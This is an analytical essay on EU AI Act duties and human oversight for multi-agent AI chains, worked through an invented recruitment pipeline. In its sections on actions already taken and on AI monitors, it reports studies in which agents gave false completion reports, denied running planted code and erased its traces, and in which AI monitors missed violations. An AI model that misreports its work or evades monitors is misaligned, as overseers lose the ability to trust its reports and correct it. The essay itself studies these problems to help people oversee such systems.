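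*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes what such agreements might contain for several of the Act's requirements. Suppliers could describe how a component performs, what might make it perform worse, and which risks they have tested for. They should "push" some information, such as a change to a matching rule, by sending it unprompted, because the provider would not know to ask. The provider can "pull", or request, other information when it investigates a complaint.

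Schnurr says that a list for human oversight still has to be developed. For the purchased checking agent, the list would have to include the cases the agent handles badly, so that the chain can send them to the recruiter, and a way to halt a check already under way. The agreement should also specify whether the seller may pass records to further agents. Without these terms, the chain's provider could hardly give the recruiter the abilities that Article 14 requires.

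Agreements become harder to obtain when suppliers have suppliers of their own. On its face, Article 25(4) requires a separate agreement between the provider and each of these suppliers. Schnurr concludes that the provider of an agentic system that analyses job applications, for example, may find it very difficult, if not impossible, to identify every relevant supplier. Schnurr recommends passing information along existing contracts instead, so that the seller of the checking agent would collect what it needs from its model supplier and pass it on. This is workable, but the Act largely does not specify what companies further up the chain owe each other.

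Schnurr finds that the written agreement appears infeasible for services that a system contacts only at run time. The operator of a web service may not know that a high-risk system is using it, and a free service is not exempt unless it is also open-source. Schnurr discusses web services, not agent registries, but the same difficulty applies to both. An orchestrator can exchange messages with an unfamiliar agent in seconds, which leaves no time to negotiate technical access or the protection of trade secrets.

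Schnurr proposes limiting Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the high-risk provider for the system in question. This would keep ordinary web services out of rules meant for high-risk AI. It would also free the registry agent's operator of any duty to the chain's provider, even though the agent's answers affected people's chances of a job. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported the series the paper appeared in, and large suppliers would benefit from a narrow reading. The argument about feasibility does not depend on their support, but it supports avoiding unknown agents as much as it supports excusing their operators.

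A registry could solve part of the problem by admitting only agents whose operators accept standard terms in advance. The Act allows the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, to recommend voluntary model terms, which could be adapted for a registry. Every listed agent would then be covered by a written agreement. But the provider would still not have tested the agent in its chain, and standard terms are unlikely to include how often a particular agent misreads a foreign nursing certificate.

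### Monitoring interactions after sale

Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting and analysing data on how their high-risk systems perform in use. Where relevant, Article 72(2) requires the analysis to cover interaction with other AI systems. This shows that the drafters expected systems to affect each other, but the provision assigns the analysis to each provider separately.

It also means that the system boundary determines when the provider must address the registry agent's risks. If the agent belongs to the recruitment system, the provider has to manage those risks before sale, although nobody has chosen the agent yet. If the agent is a separate system, the provider analyses the interaction afterwards, when some applicants may already have lost their chance at the job. The Commission's one-system rule points to the first, stricter result because the agent's answer feeds the score.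 But the agent's operator may never have intended it for recruitment, and the draft does not explain how to treat a component that joins for a single request.

The provider can manage the analysis for the bought checking agent by comparing a sample of its answers with the official registers and asking the seller about any discrepancies. The registry agent, however, may differ from one applicant to the next, so the provider may never collect enough answers from any one agent to find a pattern. It may also have no way to ask for more data. Schnurr notes that a provider typically cannot access the logs of a service it reaches over the internet, and the Act requires it to keep logs only if they are under its control.

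### Nugteren's account of the gaps

*Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, focuses on interactions between different companies' agents that no single company sees in full. Nugteren, a Mila policy fellow who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, argues that the Act assumes each provider can assess the risks within its own control. That assumption can fail when agents from different providers interact, because a harmful pattern may arise between systems that each work as intended.

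As evidence, the brief cites a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt with two older language models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. The models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when used together and in less than 3% when used separately. This shows that separate safety tests can miss what models can do in combination. The study concerned adversaries who combine models deliberately, so it does not indicate how often ordinary delegation goes wrong.

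Split control leads to what Nugteren calls fragmented visibility. Each provider analyses only its own system's interactions, and providers have no mechanism for sharing their findings. In the example of the changed surnames, several recruitment companies might use the same checking agent and each see a few odd rejections. They would notice that most of the rejected applicants were married women only if they pooled these cases.

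Incident reporting is also split. A provider of a high-risk system reports serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country concerned, while a provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk (roughly, one of the most capable models) reports to the AI Office. If a discriminatory shortlist resulted from both the model and the way the chain used it, each authority might receive only part of the explanation. If several providers' systems were involved, each provider would report only what it had logged. Even with complete logs, identifying the agent at fault is difficult. Schnurr points out that a supplier that is not itself a high-risk provider has to help with the investigation only as far as Article 25(4) requires.

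The brief supports the Commission's one-system rule but considers it incomplete, because it covers only agents that jointly serve a single high-risk purpose. For example, the draft's recruitment examples place a tool that helps candidates adapt their CVs to a vacancy outside the high-risk category, because the candidate controls it rather than the employer. If the employer's scoring agent gives much higher scores to CVs rewritten by such tools, applicants who cannot afford one are disadvantaged. The two systems serve different people and do not form one configuration, so only the provider of the employer's high-risk system must check for this effect.

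Nugteren's proposals mostly rely on guidance, standards and the AI Office, and do not require a new law:

- Before sale, providers would test how their agents behave with others, including under conflicting instructions, and say openly where they have not done so. The brief accepts that nobody can test every possible partner.
- Deployers would get templates for specifying what they require when they buy agents, such as coordination safeguards and logging.
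- Agents would carry verifiable identifiers, and providers would keep compatible logs.
- After an incident, the AI Office would have a procedure for coordinating investigations across companies. Researchers, civil society groups and users could report suspected incidents that no provider had noticed.

Nugteren also suggests that the Commission consider adding agents above a certain level of autonomy or capability to the high-risk list. That would not affect the recruitment chain, which is already high-risk, but it could make some of the agents that supply it high-risk too. Coordinated investigation would help more. Under Article 85, anyone can already complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected infringement, but a complaint does not give the authority the records of five companies in three countries.

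The brief would assign responsibility according to what each company can see. Model providers would document known interaction properties, while system providers and deployers, who know where the agents are working, would be mainly responsible for testing them there. This is sensible when the differences in what companies can see are unavoidable. Applied generally, though, it would favour a provider that chose partners it could not inspect.

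### Responsibility of the company that delegates

Other lawyers and regulators would put less weight on gaps in the Act, because existing duties bind whoever chose to delegate. The chain's provider has to ensure effective oversight of the system it sells, even when another company's agent does part of the work. If the provider cannot oversee an agent from a registry, it should not let the orchestrator use one. On this view, the missing written agreement is a reason not to send the record.

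Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, took a similar position in its February 2026 guidance on agentic AI. In the AEPD's view, an organisation that uses an agent keeps its legal responsibility even when the agent acts autonomously. The AEPD enforces data protection law, not Article 14, but the recruitment chain has to comply with both. The employer decides why and how the chain uses applicants' data, so it remains answerable for that use even if an orchestrator chose who received the data.

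Data protection law already restricts such choices. A company that processes personal data for an employer needs the employer's written authorisation before it engages another company to process the data, and it must bind that company by contract. Even if the authorisation is general, it must tell the employer about new subcontractors so that the employer can object. An orchestrator that picks an unknown agent and immediately sends it a CV could hardly satisfy these rules, whatever the Commission eventually says about Article 25.

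Nannini and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the provider's side. They say the provider's foundational task is to list exhaustively the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A provider can do this for a chain with a bought checking agent, but not for one that may contact any agent in a public registry.

The counter-view is more convincing about who must answer for the recruitment chain, but it does not solve the problem of finding out what went wrong. A provider held responsible for the chain still does not get the seller's logs, and no single provider can detect a pattern spread thinly across several companies' customers. Nugteren's proposals on investigation therefore remain useful, even if the law on responsibility is clear enough.

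Until the Commission publishes its guidelines on Article 25, the provider's safest course is to limit the orchestrator to a list of agents that the provider has tested and whose operators have signed agreements. The orchestrator can still pick a different agent for each record. If no agent on the list can check a foreign nursing qualification, the chain can mark the record as unchecked and pass it to the recruiter, who can ask the applicant for proof.

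## What a final output hides about the steps behind it

The provider of the recruitment chain has reason to worry about intermediate outputs even if a person checks the result before anyone acts on it. That final check is the simplest defence of the chain, because a recruiter who rejects a bad shortlist prevents the harm wherever the mistake arose. Managers, too, have always signed reports without reading every draft.

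The defence fails when the final result doesn't show that a mistake was made. By the time an early error reaches the recruiter, it may look like an ordinary fact. A summary can omit something important, and the chain can reject a strong applicant the recruiter never hears about. An agent may also have done something that rejecting the shortlist does not undo.

### Errors carried forward

If each of the four handoffs independently has a 0.98 probability of preserving the relevant facts about an applicant, the probability that all four do is 0.98^4, or about 0.922. About 31 of the 400 applications (7.8%) would therefore contain an error by the end.

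These figures are invented, and the count changes if errors tend to affect the same applications or if agents correct each other. Every row below assumes a 2% error rate at each handoff.

| Assumption | Applications with an error, out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Errors are independent and nobody corrects them | 31 |
| No application suffers more than one error | 32 |
| All four errors always strike the same applications | 8 |
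| The checking agent corrects half of the extraction errors | 27 |
| The checking agent corrects all of the extraction errors | 24 |
| A last comparison with the original applications corrects half of all errors | 16 |

Assuming that errors are independent gives almost the highest possible count of affected applicants. In practice, errors probably overlap, since a CV with an unusual layout may cause errors in both extraction and scoring. This overlap reduces the number of applicants affected, but leaves some with several errors.

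Errors are more worrying when they are correlated across applicants. If the extraction agent misreads a date format common in one country, it may get eight of the 400 applications wrong. That is still a 2% error rate, but all eight applicants come from the same country. The employer may have a discrimination problem, and the ten summaries would look normal.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how errors build up when a language model edits the same documents repeatedly. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields and paired each editing task with another that reversed it. For example, a model split an accounting ledger by type of expense and then merged the parts. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference was damage. Each edit took place in a new session, so the set-up imitates a handoff fairly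 well.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 96.8% after two edits and 80.9% after 20. Assuming that every pair of edits did the same proportional damage as the first would have predicted a final score of about 72%, which is too low. The same calculation would also have missed the gap that opened between GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5, which scored 91.5% and 91.1% after two edits but 48.3% and 64.1% after 20. A provider that tests each handoff separately therefore can't safely calculate how the whole chain will perform.

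Newer models have replaced the ones Laban and colleagues tested and may well do less damage. For a final check, though, the kind of damage matters more than the amount. The study found sparse but severe errors, which the models passed on without flagging, and a reader who has only the last version has no obvious reason to suspect an error.

### Whether later agents correct earlier ones

A checking agent could in principle correct a chain's errors, but only those made before its turn. Even if it caught every extraction error, about 24 applications would still contain an error, because the checking, scoring and summarising steps can also go wrong. A checking agent that runs on the same model as the extraction agent may misread the same dates in the same way.

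*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of runs from seven popular multi-agent software frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. Flaws in system design made up 44.2% of failures, agents working at cross-purposes 32.3%, and missing or inadequate verification 23.5%. The models were older than today's, so these shares have probably shifted.

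They found that low-level checks at the last stage were not enough. In one example, a chess program compiled but did not work properly. Adding a check against the task's overall goal improved success by 15.6%. For a shortlist, the equivalent would be to ask whether these are the right ten people, which is much harder than asking whether the ten summaries are complete and well written.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers 3,211 failed runs and attributes them less to the first error than to agents' failure to repair it, verify it or reach a sound agreement. The study left out successful runs, so it cannot show how often agents correct each other's mistakes. In a sequential pipeline described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later stages gave a confident probability without verifying that the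 earlier stages had supplied any substantial evidence. A scoring agent in the recruitment chain could likewise give a precise score of 61 to an applicant whose record is half empty.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on why agents let such things pass. The researchers asked AI agents to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project-manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that ran on the same model.

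The teams' software generally missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' software. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only one and five points for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. In teams, agents less often tested the assembled software on real data, less often discovered that it was missing patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they did. The gap averaged 24 points across the models and shrank to 4 once the analysis controlled for these three behaviours, so they accounted for 84% of it. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker in a second task, a news recommender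 that had to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, 3 points, which suggests that a chain's safety on one job is a poor predictor of its safety on another.

Having agents review each other's work did not consistently close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software.

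In the recruitment chain, each sub-agent has a narrow task, and none has to check whether the chain is losing good applicants. A provider could assign one agent to check for this and let it send records back for another extraction. The experiment is a good reason to try this, though it involved only Anthropic's models and no hiring tasks.

### Facts and instructions that drop out

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose an applicant has twelve years of nursing experience, the last four in management without patient contact. The summarising agent writes "twelve years of nursing experience". The recruiter, who needs someone for a ward, has no reason to doubt this and no way to tell that the record contained more.

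Omissions are harder to prevent than extraction errors, because a summary has to leave things out. Cutting a two-page CV to five lines removes most of its content, so the agent has to guess which facts the recruiter would care about. A check for false statements would not catch a wrong guess.

Agents can also drop instructions when they delegate. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a classification of failures between agents that cannot see each other's private information, includes a type called scope distortion, in which an agent delegates part of a task but omits, changes or broadens an important condition. Suppose the recruiter tells the orchestrator to count part-time experience in full, and the orchestrator leaves this out when it briefs the scoring agent. Applicants who worked part-time while raising children then score lower, although the scoring agent followed its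 instructions. The shortlist would not show the omission, but a reviewer could find it by reading the orchestrator's one instruction to the scoring agent.

That handoff is unusual because it affects all 400 applicants at once. A recruiter with ten minutes might learn more from reading the four instructions than from opening five of the 1,200 results.

### Applicants who never reach the recruiter

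Careful reading of the shortlist cannot help the 390 rejected applicants. With the invented figures, there is about a 55% chance (1 − 0.98^40) that the four handoffs introduce an error for at least one of the ten people who would be on the list if every step worked perfectly.

Many such errors would be too small to keep anyone off the list. But when one does, the next applicant moves up, so the list still has ten names and a reader can't tell from it that someone is missing.

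The recruiter is also more likely to catch errors that favor an applicant than errors that count against one. Errors that make an applicant look better tend to put that person on the shortlist, where a comparison with the CV can expose them, while errors that make an applicant look worse tend to keep the person off the list the recruiter checks. A recruiter who checked every shortlist for a year would find some overrated applicants and none of the underrated ones who were left off. The employer might then conclude that the chain is slightly too generous and tighten the scoring.

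If the people hired go on to do their jobs well, the employer learns only that the chain can find good applicants. It still can't tell whether better ones were among the 390 rejected, or whether they had something in common, such as a foreign degree. To find out, somebody has to look at rejected applications, perhaps only a sample.

The same problem arises whenever a chain narrows down a large set before a person looks at it, as when agents select which benefit claims or medical scans deserve attention. The problem is slight or absent when a chain produces one document from one source, because a reviewer can check the source for everything the document should contain.

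### Actions already taken

Rejecting the shortlist stops the hiring decision but does not undo what the agents did to produce the shortlist. By then, even the invented chain has disclosed personal data, because its checking agent sends names and registration numbers to professional registers. Commercial products can do more. Nannini and colleagues list scheduling interviews and drafting rejection emails among the typical actions of recruitment agents.

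The recruiter could ask the chain what it did, but agents' accounts of their own actions are not reliable. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts and file storage and could run commands on their own machines. In several of the eleven case studies, agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its email client and reported that it had deleted the secret, although the data was still accessible.

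The researchers were trying to make the agents fail, so the cases show that false completion reports happen but not how often. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) gives counts for a narrower situation, in which coding agents unintentionally ran planted code. Independent logs confirmed that this happened in 62 trials. The agents mentioned the problem in only 13 of their final reports, and in three of those they denied that the code had run, though the logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions.

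Inspecting the files afterwards was unreliable. The planted code left a marker when it ran, but the agent removed the marker in one trial and overwrote it with a summary of its task in another. Only a record kept outside the agent's control showed what had happened.

A false report can also pass from one agent to the next. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* includes cases in which an agent claims to have used a capability it did not use. If the checking agent writes "registration confirmed" without contacting the register, the scoring agent gives credit for it and the summary repeats it to the recruiter. The provider can guard against this by having ordinary software, outside the language model, record each query and the register's reply.

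### Finding the faulty step afterwards

Sometimes the employer does learn that a shortlist was wrong, perhaps because a rejected applicant complains. The provider then has to find out which agent caused the mistake, and the final output often doesn't show this. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of agents asked to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A calculation step correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but a later agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, which became the final answer. Someone who saw only that answer would probably have blamed the calculation.

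Nugteren cites a 2025 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI models could find the cause of failed runs from their logs. The models identified the responsible agent in at most 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours and several rounds of discussion to label the logs, and marked 15–30% of cases as uncertain.

Researchers have since improved on these results. *AgenTracer* (2026) reports that general reasoning models were mostly below 10% accuracy, and that a small model trained to trace failures did up to 18.18% better than large commercial models. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues published results for 1,228 failed runs, using a method that first works out which earlier results each agent relied on and then checks whether the agent used them faithfully. Across five sets of runs, its accuracy averaged 66.8% for identifying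 the agent at fault and 57.6% for identifying the step.

The average hides a large difference between real and artificial failures. The method found the faulty step in 80.9% of runs in one set where researchers had inserted the error. In hand-built systems that had failed on their own, it found the step in only 31.0% of runs and the responsible agent in 58.6%. A provider investigating a complaint would be dealing with a real failure. *Who&When Pro*, Liu and colleagues' 2026 collection of 12,326 failed runs with inserted errors, adds that failures become subtler as agents become more capable, so each mistake might take longer to find even though better agents would make fewer of them.

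Finding the step that caused a failure is also still harder than finding the agent responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports markedly lower accuracy for steps than for agents with every method it compared. Knowing the agent may be enough for the recruitment provider to decide which component to repair, but the provider needs to know what went wrong at the step to work out which other applicants suffered from the same mistake.

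Nugteren concludes from the 2025 figures that providers working alone cannot reasonably diagnose failures involving several agents. The newer results weaken that conclusion for a provider with complete logs of its own chain, but they help little when another company's agent did part of the work and the provider cannot access that agent's logs.

All these experiments also start from runs that are known to have failed. The recruitment chain gives no sign of failure when it drops a strong applicant. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without a clear error message. It also found that AI judges given the same final response and the correct answer could disagree about what had gone wrong. A provider that waits for complaints will therefore investigate only a few of its failures, and may misdiagnose some of those.

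### Where a final check is enough

Defenders of final checks can reply that none of this matters if someone can verify the result independently. A company that orders a program to calculate sales tax can run it on thousands of past invoices and compare the totals. If they all match, it hardly matters whether the three agents that wrote the program misunderstood each other, and reading their messages would take longer and give weaker evidence that the program works.

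The reply is right for many tasks, and software is the best example. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, Python code was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models (17 of 19) kept the documents essentially intact over 20 edits. Software failures are also easier to diagnose. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested AI judges that could run the code and its tests and read the error logs. The best judge agreed with human annotators on the cause of a failure nearly as well as the annotators agreed with each other (0.833 versus 0.929, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

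But the tests have to cover what matters. The chess program compiled, and the sepsis software could run without a fault while it sent patients home untreated. Srinivasan and colleagues' teams had patient records but often did not use them to test the whole system. The tests should also come from outside the chain, because agents that misunderstood the task may repeat the misunderstanding in their tests. And a test of the finished program does not show what the agents did while writing it, such as running planted code.

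A recruiter can verify parts of a shortlist by looking up the ten candidates' registrations and comparing their summaries with the original CVs. This might take an hour or two, and would catch invented qualifications and some misleading omissions. However, the shortlist also implies that these ten people are better suited than the other 390 applicants. To verify that independently, the recruiter would have to read all 400 applications, which takes about 33 hours at five minutes each. Even then, the recruiter would have no correct shortlist to compare the results with, and two experienced recruiters might choose different people.

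The mistakes a final check can catch therefore depend on how the chain rejects applicants. If the only ground for rejection were a missing nursing registration, the employer could use a separate program to look up every rejected applicant in the official register and correct any mistake the same day. The employer could not check a score this way, because no record shows whether an applicant deserved 61 or 74.

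## Ways to oversee a chain without reviewing every step

A person reviewing every step of the recruitment chain would have to look at each applicant's record, check, score and place in the ranking. With 400 applications and four handoffs, that is 1,600 intermediate outputs. The review would take about 27 hours at one minute per output, which is a short time to compare a record with a two-page CV. Reading all 400 applications by hand takes about 33 hours, so the chain would save the employer less than a working day.

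Article 14 allows forms of oversight that take less work than reviewing every step. An approval gate stops the chain until a person approves the next action. In continuous monitoring, a person follows the chain while it runs. In alert-triggered intervention, an automatic check monitors the chain, and a person acts when the check raises an alarm. In retrospective review, a person examines the work after the chain finishes. In anticipatory oversight, before the agents start, a person sets their limits, their priorities and the conditions under which they should call someone.

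The differences matter most when nobody can reverse an action. Suppose another chain reads suppliers' invoices, matches them with orders and pays them by instant transfer, which the bank cannot recall.

| Form of oversight | What the person sees | When they can act | What they can still undo | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The invoice, order and bank details for each payment above a set amount | Before the transfer | Everything, because no money has moved | Smaller payments, and errors that all the documents share |
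| Continuous monitoring | Running totals and a list of transfers | While the chain runs | Payments still in the queue | A wrong payment that looks like the others |
| Alert-triggered intervention | Payments that look unusual, such as one to a new bank account | Before the transfer if the alert holds the payment, otherwise afterwards | The payment, if the alert held it | Anything the check does not recognise |
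| Retrospective review | Completed payments, or a sample of them | After the transfer | Nothing directly, though they can ask for a refund | Payments outside the sample |
| Anticipatory oversight | Draft limits and the results of test runs | Before any agent starts | Any limit, because there are no payments yet | Situations that nobody thought of |

Only a gate, or an alert that holds the payment, lets a person catch a particular mistake before the money is sent. The recruitment chain leaves more time to catch mistakes, since several days may pass between the shortlist and the interviews.

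### Approval gates

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) treats a human checkpoint as a component of the software, alongside the agents and their tools. Execution pauses there until a person gives permission, clarification or other input.

In the recruitment chain, the last useful place for a gate is before the employer sends any rejections. Approving 390 rejections at five minutes each would take more than 32 hours. A provider might therefore require approval only for the closest cases, say ranks 11 to 50, which would take a little over three hours. But a gate helps only with mistakes among the cases its designer chose to check, so the reviewer would still miss the strong candidate whom a misread date pushed down to sixtieth place.

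Singapore's guidance has a similar weakness. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. The framework describes four levels of human involvement, in which a person directs and approves every step; approves significant steps and can take over at any time; approves only critical steps or failures; or only observes, perhaps with an audit afterwards.

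This is more specific than the AI Act, which mostly leaves it to the provider's risk assessment to decide where gates go. But IMDA's examples of critical steps, deleting a database and making a payment above a set amount, are single, conspicuous actions that software can easily intercept. The harm in the recruitment chain comes from 390 rejections, none of which looks critical on its own. IMDA does name biased hiring decisions as a risk, and it advises organisations to audit their human oversight regularly, which Article 14 does not mention. According to a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, the updated framework encourages organisations to pair human audits with automated monitoring. That combination suits recruitment better than checkpoints alone.

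### What an approval covers

An action that a person has approved may no longer be right by the time the agent carries it out. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), someone approves the payment of an invoice, and the company then blocks the vendor. The paper proposes a system that turns each approval into permission to carry out one specific action once. The permission lapses if the target, the amount or the relevant circumstances change. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in purchasing, where a manager approves an order because there is capacity for it, but another process uses up that capacity before the order goes through.

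An approval can also end up covering things the person never considered. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), a proposed set of rules for releasing agents' work, forbids using the approval of one document or risk as approval of another, unless an explicit policy allows it. For example, a recruiter who confirms that ten summaries match the CVs has not approved 390 rejection letters.

None of this helps if the agent can act without approval. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that the person who approved a software change used to hold the login needed to put it into effect, so the same person did both. Now an agent may hold the login while a person reviews the change on another screen, so the agent can go ahead whatever the person decides. The paper proposes giving the login only to a separate program that checks for a valid approval before it acts.

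Such a program is an external constraint of the kind Nannini and colleagues call for. They do not regard an instruction such as "do not delete files" as a security control, since a malicious input may lead the model to ignore it. An agent that summarises emails should have a connection that lets it read the inbox but not send or delete anything. Likewise, the payment software should refuse any unapproved transfer of more than €10,000, so that the limit does not depend on the agent following an instruction to ask first.

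In a chain, the limits also have to cover the messages between agents. Otherwise, an agent without access to the bank might ask an agent with access to make the payment. Nannini and colleagues cite a system by Ji and colleagues that controls privileges where agents exchange messages and does not rely on each agent's prompt. But they also cite a survey by Kim and colleagues, which found that current defences do not stop agents from doing harm with permissions they legitimately hold. For example, the scoring agent is allowed to give scores, so no access limit would stop it from scoring unfairly.

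### Holding only the work that depends on the decision

Nannini and colleagues propose that when an action is awaiting a person's approval, the software trace which planned actions depend on its result, suspend only those, and let the rest continue. Once the person decides, the software would check the suspended actions against current conditions before releasing them.

*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* tested something similar with money transfers. While one transfer awaited approval, the test attempted 16 unrelated transfers and one competing transfer. Two versions of the proposed system let all 16 unrelated transfers finish before the decision and still preserved the pending approval. One version made the competing transfer wait before refusing it, and the other refused it immediately. No other method in the comparison preserved every pending approval, though this protection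 required engineering work.

In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent receives a notice that an approval is pending and works on other tasks in the meantime. After approval, the software resumes from a saved copy of the suspended work, so the details the person approved cannot change. But the saved copy would not show that the company has since blocked the vendor, so the later check against current conditions is necessary.

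The recruitment chain would gain less from this than the payment chain. If the checking agent cannot confirm one applicant's foreign qualification, the chain can hold that applicant's score and continue scoring the other 399. But it cannot complete the ranking, because the held score might change who is in the top ten. The recruiter would have to either answer before the ranking starts or accept a provisional shortlist.

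The hold also has to cover everything that uses the doubtful result. In *Beyond Object Validation*, the rules say that blocking an item also blocks anything derived from it, and that a blocked claim must not remain in a summary or a stored copy. While the qualification is in doubt, no summary should describe it as confirmed.

### Monitoring the chain while it runs

If the recruitment chain takes 20 minutes, it produces 80 intermediate outputs a minute. Nobody can read that fast, so the person watching would see summary figures, such as the share of failed checks or the average score for each country of training. Although these figures would not reveal a single misread date, they could show that failed checks had doubled since the last vacancy, and the recruiter could stop the run before anyone received a rejection.

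Totals are also hard to interpret without something to compare them with. A provider that serves hundreds of employers may be better placed to watch for changes in the rate of failed checks, because it knows the usual rate and an employer with a single vacancy does not. This only helps if someone at the employer can act on the provider's warning.

### Checking a sample afterwards

In retrospective review, the recruiter can choose applicants at random and compare their complete files with the original applications. If 7.8% of the files contain an error and the recruiter recognises every error, the probability of finding at least one in a sample of *n* files is about 1 − 0.922^n. For 38 files, this is about 95%. At five minutes per file, reviewing the sample takes just over three hours.

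Checking a sample is an efficient way to find out whether the chain makes mistakes, but it corrects very few of them. A sample of 38 contains about three flawed files on average, which leaves about 28 among the 362 that nobody opened. Whether the recruiter can find those 28 depends on the cause. If all three errors come from the same date format, the provider can search for every application that uses it and run those again. If the errors have nothing in common, the recruiter has to read more files or discard the run.

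Sampling is weaker when an error affects only a small group. Suppose the chain misreads the dates of eight applicants, all from one country. A sample of 38 files has only a slightly better than even chance of including any of them. By the same formula, a 95% chance requires 149 files. The recruiter can do much better by taking a separate sample from each group that the chain might treat differently, such as applicants with foreign qualifications.

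The calculation also assumes that the recruiter recognises every flawed file in the sample. If the recruiter recognises only half of them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 38 falls from 95% to 78%. Experiments are needed to measure how well people actually do at such tasks. The recruiter also has to take the sample before the interviews for it to help this round of applicants.

### Alerts and AI monitors

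An automatic check can direct the recruiter's time to the files most likely to be wrong. Suppose it flags 80% of the 31 flawed files and 5% of the 369 sound ones. The recruiter receives 43 files, 25 of them flawed, and needs about three and a half hours to read them. A random sample takes nearly as long to read and contains about three flawed files.

Simple rules can raise some of these alerts, for instance when a date is missing or a register search returns no result. The conditions can also depend on the individual case. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a credit score close to the cut-off, which a person should check more carefully because a small error could change the outcome. In recruitment, the equivalent would be the applicants just below tenth place. Nannini and colleagues also say that no existing software adjusts the level of oversight to each action in the way they think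 Article 14 requires.

Rules cannot easily detect whether a summary has left out something important, so developers increasingly use AI models as monitors. Typically, one advanced AI agent now reviews another's actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Such a monitor could read all 1,600 intermediate outputs. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can trigger an automatic safeguard or human review, but that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

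The institute's recent findings are a reason not to rely too heavily on AI monitors. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, from tests of advanced models before their release, that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. These tests concern agents that do something undesirable, not agents that misread a CV, so they apply more directly to a chain that can send money or change records.

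Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, notes the institute's warning that models from one family may share blind spots. It describes a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra monitored the company's earlier GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only a log of actions and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI did not say how many cases this involved or why the monitor did worse with the reasoning, and in other studies access to the reasoning helped. Still, a provider should test whether giving the monitor more to read improves its judgment.

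An AI monitor cannot be the overseer, however good it is, because Article 14 requires a natural person. This matters in practice because the monitor determines what the recruiter sees. In the example with 43 alerts, six flawed files trigger no alert, so a recruiter who opens only the flagged files will miss them. The recruiter should also read a random sample of unflagged files and be able to change what triggers an alert. Even then, a random sample of 38 of the 357 unflagged files would have only about an even chance of including at least one of the six.

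Some people would give automated supervisors a larger role. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a discussion on the European Commission's Futurium forum, Remy Wehrung suggests that compliance agents could check whether human oversight was available and effective at a given moment. Mototsugu Shiraki replies that such an agent can verify that somebody performed an oversight step, but cannot supply the reasons for their decision. Shiraki's reply is persuasive, because an agent could confirm that the recruiter opened a file and clicked "approve", but not that the recruiter had a good reason to.

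### Setting the terms before the agents start

Gates, alerts and reviews all respond to something the agents have done or are about to do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) calls this reactive oversight and argues that it cannot be enough for agents. If a person intervenes in every action, the agent loses the autonomy that made it worth using, but someone who looks only at overall patterns may see the harm too late.

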